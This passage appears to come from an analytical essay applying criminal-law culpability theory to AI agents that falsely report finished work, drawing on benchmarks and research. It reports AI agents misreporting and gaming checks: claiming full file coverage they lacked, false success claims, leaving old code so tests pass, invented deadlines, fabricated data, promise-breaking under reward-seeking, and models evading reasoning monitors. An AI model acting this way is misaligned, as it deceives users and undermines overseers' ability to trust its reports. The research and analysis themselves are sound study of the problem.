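| Touched every file | 366 | n/a | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Incomplete, left it undisclosed | 213 | 27.5% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Some of the overclaims are hard to explain as slips. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files in the release task, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them. The only planted defect it missed was in one of those 46.

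The omissions are different because every explicit statement in them may be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. A reader would probably assume that the agent had read the files, so the report falsely implies something about the agent's own acts. A count of plain falsehoods should include the 409 overclaims but not the 213 omissions, which should be counted separately.

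The models' ranking depends on which of these is counted. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, while the share with explicit overclaims ranged from 9.8% for Grok-4.6 to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Grok left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs, so its low overclaim figure doesn't mean it was unusually open. Opus 5 had no omissions, so all of its misleading reports contained an explicit false claim.

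Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). These figures count individual defects, although Smyth and colleagues at one point describe them as the chance of missing at least one. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the misses came from incomplete reading, not from the false claim itself. The agents that admitted their gaps missed the most, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. But these agents had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

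An agent might wrongly believe that it had covered everything because a subagent told it so. Its claim would then be closer to an unverified report about someone else's work than to a falsehood about its own. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But subagents' reports can't explain most of the overclaims by Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, the two proprietary models that often delegated, because 63 of their 87 overclaims came in runs without subagents.

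Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with an explicit overclaim fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8% because a larger proportion didn't disclose their gaps.

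### How far the OverclaimBench figures generalise

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agentic work in general. They used only five tasks and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, and if they overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates would be higher.

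*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives some idea of what happens on easier work. It tested fourteen combinations of model and software on small coding tasks, each of which offered a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Over 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The worst two did so twice. The 52.8% figure is therefore best read as applying to long, tedious jobs that the agent has already left partly undone.

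The figures also depend on how the judge classified the wording. Smyth and colleagues had it assess each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still classify some reports differently from a human user. Its classifications don't affect the 67.9% figure, which comes directly from the transcripts.

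### False success: did the task get done?

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied claims about outcomes. He defines false success as an agent claiming that it completed a task when a programmatic check of the environment shows that it didn't. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one.

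His first dataset comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It contains 9,876 runs by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani doesn't conclude that the customer's checks caused the difference, because there was only one such domain and it had 15 false successes.

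The second set comes from AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. At the end of a task, an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with one of these entries, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes.

That figure covers only some of the AppWorld failures. Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, because their entries didn't show how they judged their own work. He also left out runs that stopped without writing anything, including 1,042 from the two designs he kept. If those 1,042 runs are counted as failures, false successes make up about 49% of the total. The AppWorld runs also used much older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so they are weak evidence about how often current agents falsely report success.

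Advani's results cover reported outcomes that turned out to be false, whether or not the agent had checked them. A customer-service agent might have issued a refund request and misread the reply, or never issued one. In the second case, its own transcript would contradict its report, much as in OverclaimBench. There are signs that this happened in AppWorld, where the best predictors of false success were sequences in which the agent only looked things up. But Advani's labels compare the final claim with the final state, so they don't separate these cases from ones where the agent acted and wrongly assumed it had worked.

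### Why a confident report can mislead a judge

There are too many transcripts for people to read, so developers often ask another language model whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench under five sets of instructions. He scored how well they told false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when he gave them the full task specification.

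The judges did worse than guessing when comparing false successes with honest failures, scoring between 0.18 and 0.30. Both kinds of run had failed, but the judges were more likely to recognise the failure when the agent admitted it. Advani examined three of the judges more closely and found that confident wording raised their ratings of how complete a run was by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. He also had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. For two judges, this changed the verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

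Confident wording only partly explains the judges' low scores. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to just 0.64. The AppWorld agents wrote no closing messages, and judges did no better there, with a best score of 0.54. Advani found that judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

The judge models in his study are now old, but a newer model still needs to be told how to check. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra real work reports with their transcripts and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked unfaithful. When the same model had to identify each claim and compare it with the records, using the researchers' list of common errors, it flagged 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. The researchers caution that the annotations may share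 some errors with the detector. An investigator can also compare each claim with the records by hand, instead of asking whether the report seems honest overall.

### What the transcript can settle in the payment example

L's claim that the bug is fixed is about the world, but L's own transcript contradicts it because it contains a test and its failing result. Something similar can happen in practice. *BOBA* found that in at least 43 of 300 misses, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in the final grading, and the agent had last described that test as failing. An agent like this that then reports success is in L's position unless it had good reason to discount the result.

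U, G and N differ only in what they believed, so their transcripts may be identical, each showing an edit and then a message with no test in between. Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Advani measured what agents believed when they reported, so we can't tell from their figures how many false reports came from agents like U. To tell, we would need separate evidence of how likely the agent thought failure was.

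## Second step: establish how likely the agent took failure to be

Under the risk-based theory, an agent is to blame only for risks it was aware of. An investigator therefore has to decide what counts as being aware of a risk, and then look for evidence of that awareness in a language model.

### Vague awareness of danger

People seldom think a risk through before they take it. Simons notes that many people commit crimes on impulse or in a blur, only vaguely recognizing the danger. If culpability required people to consider, as they acted, exactly what harm might follow and how likely it was, hardly anyone would be culpable.

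Ferzan took up this problem in *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), an article about people who know that an act is dangerous but don't spell out to themselves what the danger is. She argued that they are culpable, because they chose the act knowing it was dangerous. She also thought the law might overstate their culpability by grouping them with people who had thought the risk through. In *Crime and Culpability*, according to Simons, she and Alexander treat such a person as aware of whatever specific risks a second's thought would have brought to mind.

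Simons tests this with two drivers. Red runs a red light with a vague sense that it is dangerous. If she thought for a moment, she would realise that she might hit a pedestrian. Alexander and Ferzan count her as aware of that risk, since she must mean something by "this is dangerous", and whatever she means is part of her choice. Green looks away from the road for a couple of seconds to change a CD. He would also see the risk at once if he paused, but he never thinks of danger. Green seems merely negligent, so the theory should excuse him.

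Simons doubts that Alexander and Ferzan can distinguish the two drivers. Red might only think "I shouldn't do this", because running a light is against the rules, without any clear idea of why. Green might feel slightly uneasy as he reaches for the CD. Each would then be somewhat conscious that he ought to be more careful, and Simons argues that if this is enough to make one of them culpable, it is enough for both. He also imagines a Green who feels no unease but would admit, if asked, that he ought to be watching the road. This Green could correct his inattention just by looking up, and Simons asks why that inattention isn't culpable enough.

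Even if vague awareness is enough, we still have to establish how large a risk the person was aware of. Red's feeling might come from a belief that she will probably kill somebody, or from a belief that she will hit a parked car. Alexander and Ferzan would go by what she would honestly say if asked. Simons replies that there may be no fact about which belief caused the feeling, although this could determine whether she gets a fine or life in prison.

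So far, U is an easy case because it has a definite credence of 0.70 that its report is false. A more realistic version might write "I should really test this" and then report success. This agent resembles Red if "should" expresses doubt about the fix. But if the project's instructions require a test before every commit, the agent may only be noting that rule. Even if it does doubt the fix, we can't tell whether the doubt is as small as G's or as large as U's. The report would be culpable either way, but we can't say how culpable.

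N is like the Green who feels no unease. If someone asked N whether an untested fix might fail, it would probably say yes straight away. Alexander and Ferzan excuse N because this thought played no part in its decision to send the message. Simons doesn't accept that failing to notice a risk is always an excuse, though he wouldn't punish every such lapse.

An investigator can often take a language model almost back to the moment before it reported, by restoring the text it had in front of it and adding a question. Nobody can do this with Red to find out what she meant when she ran the light. But the question may give the model a thought it didn't have before. If N answers "about 70%", this shows what N can work out when prompted, not what it had in mind when it reported. Evidence from before anyone asked is therefore more valuable.

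### What agents write before they report

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or reply. The clearest evidence of U's state of mind would be a doubt in that reasoning ("I haven't run this and it may well fail") followed by an unqualified claim of success.

Researchers had Claude Opus 5 grade 8,600 real coding sessions, looking for messages that would make a user think the work was more complete or better tested than the agent's own evidence supported. In the public part of the collection, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case. A case could count as severe because the agent recorded a doubt in its reasoning and then claimed certainty, which is how U would look. But whatever the agent believed, a case could also count because unreviewed code had reached production or because the agent had invented a result. So the 1.8% doesn't measure how often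 agents make reports they doubt.

One of the sessions shows how hard it can be to infer belief from written reasoning. An agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice. It saved these choices to a file as the user's decisions, and when the user objected, it admitted that it had made them all up. Its earlier reasoning contains no doubt, so an investigator who took that reasoning at face value would conclude that the agent believed its report. The later admission could lead an investigator to conclude instead that the agent had lied, but the agent may have only reread the empty answers and described what they showed.

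In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky examines falsehoods in the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents with their own computers share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without finding a case in which an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. Tekofsky mentions that other researchers have produced such cases in experiments, though rarely. There were, however, many false statements in the Village that happened to suit the agent making them.

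In the best example, several Claude agents emailed charities to promote a benefits-screening tool that one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had built. Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's memory, which was part of every prompt it received, contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, because the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

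Under the theory, the verdict on Opus 4.1 depends on whether the rejection played any part in its decision to send those emails. The information was available throughout, but Sam and Ruth also still knew that their child was in the bath, in the sense that a reminder would have made them remember immediately. If the rejection played no part, Alexander and Ferzan would have to excuse Opus 4.1, as they excuse Sam and Ruth.

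Another model, OpenAI's o3, often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data. Tekofsky suspects that o3 later forgot the data was fake, because the software periodically compresses an agent's memory and the warning gets lost. If so, o3 might have believed its later reports. Any culpable choice would then have been the earlier one to leave the data without a lasting label, and only if o3 realised at the time that it might forget.

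The lack of a written plan to lie is weak evidence about U, because U needn't intend to deceive anyone. It may hope that the fix works and that the user will never have a reason to complain. A recorded doubt would distinguish U from G or N, and an investigator who searched only for declared intentions to lie would miss that doubt.

Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as evidence. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found its newest model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers had told them to. It had seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. An absence of written doubt is therefore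 weaker evidence that the agent was confident, although these results don't show that Astra conceals doubts about its everyday work.

### Probabilities that agents give when asked

Another approach is to ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software repairs that change about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run tests. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it and after the patch was finished. In a further condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating.

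| Mean estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Almost all the errors are overestimates. The exception is Claude, whose estimates three-quarters of the way through were 10 points too low. Across all models and methods, the models gave failed repairs a 70% or higher chance of success in 62% of estimates, but gave successful repairs a chance below 30% in only 11%.

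The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successful repairs from failed ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on estimates made after the work was finished. Their drop in confidence during the work was little better as a warning, because it was similar whether or not the repair succeeded.

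The table makes it hard to assign an agent a single credence. On the payment bug, Claude's mean estimate would give a perceived expected harm of 83 units near the end of the work and 39 after finishing. The later estimate is more relevant because the culpable act is sending the report. But a separate agent made that estimate by reading the patch, without having done the work. It is evidence of how the model tends to rate such a patch, and only indirect evidence of what the agent that sent the report believed.

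In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) avoided this problem by asking the working agent itself. They ran five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of repairs, and after every tool call asked the model how likely it was to succeed in the end. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Kaddour and colleagues instead found a mid-task decline with Opus 4.5, so the direction of change may depend on the model or on whether the working agent itself is asked. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than those that didn't.

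All the models in these two studies now have successors, which may judge themselves more accurately. Barkan and colleagues found that on short, single-step coding tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but they saw no such trend in the GPT or Llama models.

The probability a model states might also have nothing to do with how it acts. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine coding jobs, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. The models' stated probabilities of success strongly predicted which jobs they accepted, and their choices were roughly rational given those probabilities. The choices were still often poor, but only because the probabilities were too high. This is the best reason for treating a stated probability as something like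 a belief, since a belief about risk ought to affect what an agent is willing to do. Similar evidence about reporting would be better still, such as whether agents run more tests when their stated confidence is low.

Weaker models may have no usable estimate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. Before training, its ability to tell successes from failures was close to chance in all three settings. In one comparison on the shopping tasks, it gave a readable number in 8% of samples, and the software recorded 50% for the rest. A recorded 50% here means that the agent gave no readable estimate, as N would, not that it thought success and failure equally likely.

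When Hathidara trained the model on whether its attempts actually succeeded, its calibration error (the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 on the household tasks. But most of the improvement came from learning which tasks the model was likely to fail. It remained much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An agent trained this way might learn that payment bugs are hard to fix, yet have no specific estimate of whether the fix it has just made works.

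When an investigator is judging culpability, it is a mistake to correct a stated probability for the model's known bias, because the correction replaces what the agent believed with what it should have believed. The correction does help a user who wants to know whether to trust a report. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01.

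### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from those numbers.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave four small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one of the earlier steps with a wrong one. Their probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 where guessing scores 0.5. But the probes predicted whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong little better than chance. When the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence, the models used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

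The probe shows that an error leaves a detectable trace in the model, but not that the model treated the trace as a reason to doubt its answer, or could have done so. A person's pulse may likewise quicken before they notice a danger, so measuring it would not show that they were aware of the risk. Goel and colleagues describe their finding as "knowing but not saying", but "knowing" is too strong for assigning blame. However, the models were small and the problems artificial, so larger agents may make better use of what they represent.

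*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes something closer to awareness. The researchers developed a technique, the Jacobian lens, for finding the representations that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment. They call these representations the J-space. The model can report what is in its J-space, deliberately hold it there and use it for the unspoken steps of a reasoning problem. For example, according to Anthropic's companion post, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, Claude can use it to work out the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

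If the possibility that the fix will fail is active in the J-space while an agent writes its message, the agent could mention the doubt, weigh it or decide to run the test because of it. Being able to use the doubt in these ways is a plausible functional counterpart of the awareness that Alexander and Ferzan require. If a probe can find the doubt but the agent can't use it, the agent is more like N.

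This test would have limits even if it worked well. Anthropic says that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. An agent might therefore write "The payment bug is fixed" as a stock phrase, with no thought of failure in the J-space. And finding the idea of failure there wouldn't show how likely the agent took failure to be, since the agent might be thinking that failure is likely or that it has ruled failure out. The technique might help tell U from N, but would help much less in telling U from G.

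None of this requires the model to feel anything. Gurnee and colleagues were inspired by a neuroscience theory that explains conscious access by a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Whether such a workspace in a language model would be conscious is a separate question, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) raise in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

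Comparing U and L doesn't require settling whether either has conscious experience. Alexander and Ferzan insist on awareness because someone who is aware of a risk can hold back on account of it. For that, the estimate of the risk has to be available when the agent chooses, and it can be available whether or not the agent experiences having it. They already allow that Red's specific beliefs about the danger may be preconscious. Their talk of conscious choice gives some support to the view that nothing without experience can deserve blame, but that view would excuse L as much as U.

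### Why overconfidence reduces blame

G may be U with worse judgment. Suppose the two agents made the same edit on the same evidence, and that fixes of this kind fail 70% of the time. Only U recognises this. On this theory, U is therefore far more culpable, even though it has the more accurate view of its own work.

The calibration studies suggest that this is common. If GPT-5.2-Codex were as confident about the payment bug as it was on average after finishing a repair, its perceived expected harm would be 27 units, but its actual failure rate would make the expected harm 65. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures would be 23 and 78. Before starting a repair, Gemini put the chance of failure at only 1% on average. A developer could even make an agent less culpable by training it to be more confident, without preventing any false reports.

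Alexander and Ferzan would accept this result. Ingram, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, sums up their argument in their own phrase, "culpability entails control". A driver who doesn't know about a fault in her tyres controls whether she drives, but not the risk the fault creates. Alexander and Ferzan add that she has no reason, from her own point of view, to look for the fault. The same is true of the overconfident agent. If it thinks the chance of failure is 1%, running the test looks like giving up 2 units to avoid an expected loss of 1, so blaming it for not testing would mean blaming it for acting sensibly on its beliefs.

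Their critics think the fault lies elsewhere. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that a person can be culpable for an unnoticed risk if their failure to notice it shows indifference to other people rather than a physical or mental limitation. Peter Westen makes a similar claim about disregard for the values the law protects. Ingram defends this approach using the work of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, for whom blame depends on how well a person responds to moral reasons, not on choice or self-control. In one of Arpaly's cases, Jane fails to return a book she has borrowed. She is blameworthy if she forgot because she didn't much care about her friend, but not if severe depression kept her from returning it.

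On this view, the investigator must ask why the agent was overconfident. Overrating its own work in particular would look more like self-interest than overrating all work. Kaddour and colleagues compared how two models rated their own patches and each other's on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches. This looks more like a general defect of judgment than favouritism, and it gives Duff and Arpaly less to object to than a self-serving bias would.

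Simons instead uses the reasonable person to judge whether we could fairly expect the agent to have noticed the risk. The instruction to look for bugs is a rough test of this. In one case, a reviewing agent gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. When the researchers told a reviewer on the same model to look for problems, it found that another part of the code would still leave out the new field, and it put the chance at 25%. The patch did fail. But this reviewer had searched the code for faults, which took more than the moment's thought that would have been enough for Green.

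The overall results are less clear than that case. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 points), so it made the model more pessimistic without helping it recognise failures. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance. It would be harsh to blame an agent for missing a fault that it can't find when told to look. If a model does find such faults once prompted, the excuse that it had no control over its ignorance is much weaker, and Simons's argument is stronger.

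The excuse also covers only the agent. A developer who has measured the gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate is aware of the risk even if the agent isn't. If the developer releases the agent without warning users, Alexander and Ferzan's inequality applies to that decision, using the developer's estimate of the failure rate rather than the agent's.

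## Third step: weigh the agent's reasons for reporting without checking

Once an investigator knows how likely the agent thought failure was, they still need to find out why it sent the message anyway. Those reasons are the other half of Alexander and Ferzan's inequality.

### Five grades of reason

Alexander and Ferzan propose that juries sort an actor's reasons into five grades, in a passage that Simons quotes from *Crime and Culpability*:

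- evil reasons, which make the actor much more culpable
- antisocial reasons, which make the actor more culpable
- trivial reasons, which make no difference
- decent reasons, which make the actor much less culpable but don't justify the act
- weighty reasons, which justify the act or excuse the actor

In the inequality, evil and antisocial reasons have negative values, and a reason is weighty if its value is large enough to balance the risk. Alexander and Ferzan admit they can't list everything that belongs in each grade of reason. Simons complains that their sample jury instruction gives jurors no guidance on what kinds of reason can justify a risk.

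Under that instruction, the actor weighs each reason by how likely they think its underlying facts are to be true. Suppose the user with the payment bug wants to reopen an online shop for a sale at noon, but the test would run past noon. Reopening in time would be worth 50 units. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the sale is at noon, the deadline counts for 40 units. If it only vaguely suspects the user is in a hurry and puts the chance at 10%, the deadline counts for 5.

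Jurors would also count any justifying reason that the actor knew about, even if it wasn't why he acted. An agent that skipped the test to look successful could still appeal to the noon sale if it knew about the sale at the time. Segev (2025), in *Motivating Reasons, Moral Culpability, and Criminal Law*, examines an argument that starts instead from the premise that culpability ultimately depends on the reasons that actually motivate people. On that premise, the sale wouldn't help the agent. An investigator should therefore record separately what the agent knew that might justify its report and what seems to have motivated it.

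### The low cost of saying "not tested"

Alexander and Ferzan weren't writing about software agents, but the usual reasons for skipping a test are fairly easy to classify. Saving 2 units of effort is trivial. Meeting a real deadline is decent, or weighty if enough depends on it. Reaching a budget limit, such as a cap on how much text the agent may process, is also decent, because the agent may be unable to run the test. Wanting to look successful is antisocial if the agent can do so only by giving the user a false impression.

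Most of these are reasons for skipping the test. Leaving out the words "not tested" is a separate choice that needs its own reason. U, which did not test and thinks failure is likely, would have saved the same 2 units of effort by writing "Fixed, not tested". The saved effort therefore doesn't justify the unqualified claim, and weighing those 2 units against U's perceived expected harm of 70 is too generous to U.

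| Reason | Likely grade | Support for skipping the test | Support for leaving out "not tested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving 2 units of effort | Trivial | Enough only if the chance of failure is below 2% | None |
| Meeting a deadline | Decent or weighty | Depends on the stakes and on how real the agent thinks the deadline is | None, unless there is no way to add the words |
| Running out of budget | Decent | Strong if the agent can't afford the test | None |
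| Wanting to look successful | Antisocial | Counts against the agent | Counts against the agent |

An agent that is short of time can still add two words, and an agent near the end of its budget can stop and say so. The user can then spend 2 units on the test instead of unknowingly risking 100. An agent that discloses usually loses only the appearance of having finished the job properly.

Alexander and Ferzan's discussion of self-defence supports counting the alternatives in this way. The law normally requires defensive force to be both necessary and proportionate. According to Simons, Alexander and Ferzan ask whether necessity is just part of proportionality. If it is, there is little to justify force that someone could easily have avoided, or a risk that an agent could have removed by adding two words.

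However, they don't always insist on the least harmful option. In one of their cases, a bystander can let a runaway trolley kill five people, divert it to a track where it will kill two, or divert it to one where it will kill one. They would permit either diversion, because they worry that a bystander who was allowed to divert the trolley only to the best track might do nothing. This doesn't help U, because both diversions are better than doing nothing, while a flat report that is probably false is worse than no report.

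### A case where the unverified report is justified

Suppose the shop's owner will decide at noon whether to reopen, and until then the agent can reply only through a form with two options, "fixed" and "not fixed". The test still wouldn't finish by noon. If the agent selects "not fixed", the shop stays closed and misses the sale. If it selects "fixed" and is wrong, the owner loses 100 units.

G has a perceived expected harm of 10 units. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that the shop will reopen safely and gain 50, an expected gain of 45, so it is justified in selecting "fixed" without testing. U isn't, because its perceived expected harm is 70 and a 30% chance of gaining 50 gives an expected gain of only 15. With these stakes, an agent is justified in selecting "fixed" without testing if it thinks the chance of failure is below one in three.

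The justification holds only while the form is the agent's only way to reply. If the agent writes a full report that afternoon, it has no similar reason for not mentioning that it skipped the test.

### What agents' reasons seem to be

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes how agents overstate their success. Greenblatt relied mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the AI tries to look as if it performed well, possibly at the expense of its other objectives.

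In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

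He found that agents typically admitted such gaps at once when he asked. This suggests that they could easily have disclosed them earlier, although they may have thought of the gaps only because he asked.

When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 sometimes blamed time constraints that didn't exist. Greenblatt says it is hard to tell whether the AIs believe their excuses. This matters under the risk-based theory, because a nonexistent deadline counts in an agent's favour if the agent sincerely believed in it, but not if the agent made it up afterwards.

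When Greenblatt gave agents a budget, they used it as an excuse to stop early. Opus 4.5 also often declared a task finished just before it filled its context window. He finds this less concerning than other reasons for stopping, but he still objects that the agent didn't mention the unfinished parts. His complaint matches the table, since running out of context can justify stopping but not hiding that the work is incomplete.

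He also noticed, with less confidence, that agents were reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests they could be sure of passing. He guesses that failed tests coincided with low reward in training, so the models learned to avoid seeing them.

Greenblatt suspects that most of this behaviour comes from "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb that AIs learn by training on tasks whose results are hard to check. A commenter in *There are two distinct safety problems with handing off alignment research* thinks he undersells the problem, because everything he describes is consistent with AIs trying as hard as they can to do what training would reward. If Greenblatt is right, the agent may not be consciously acting on a wish to look successful, and Alexander and Ferzan would find it hard to count that wish as an aggravating reason. U would still be culpable, because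 it believed that failure was likely and had no adequate reason for the unqualified claim. The dispute over motive affects only whether its motive made it more culpable, and by how much.

Greenblatt's evidence comes only from his own experience. He gave his agents unusually hard tasks that were difficult to check, and often left them to work alone for long periods. He expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary, closely supervised coding, and thought it about 70% likely that the specific behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But Smyth and colleagues found that newer models overclaim too, so the pattern isn't confined to the two models he used.

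### Testing whether beliefs about reward change behaviour

Asking an agent why it did something is a poor way to find out. When questioned, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but Greenblatt thinks its answer is little better as evidence than another AI's reading of the transcript.

Changing what the agent believes is a better test. If it acts partly because it expects a reward, it should act differently when it believes a different action will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study models' sensitivity to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In the paper, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour.

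The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no example of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that its developers shared it.

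Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. The models were versions saved early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
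| Believes the grader rewards task completion | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared when the models had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. On neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though the trend was weaker on some tasks. Redwood Research's training had led two other models to cheat on coding tests, and these were more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original versions. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

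For the late checkpoint, this is good evidence about motive. Suppose that in any run where it would break its promise if it expected a reward for honesty, it would also break it if it expected a reward for completion. Then about nine in ten of its broken promises in the completion condition (78 of every 87) depended on its belief about the grader. For the early checkpoint, the figure is only four in ten, so most of its broken promises would have happened under either belief.

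We can't apply these proportions to a work report from a released agent. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency on a particular kind of task, and they measured it in a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Their honesty tests concerned promises and regulatory figures, not claims that a job was done. The extra training may also have had unintended effects on the models. Even a model that is sensitive to reward on average might send a particular false report out of habit.

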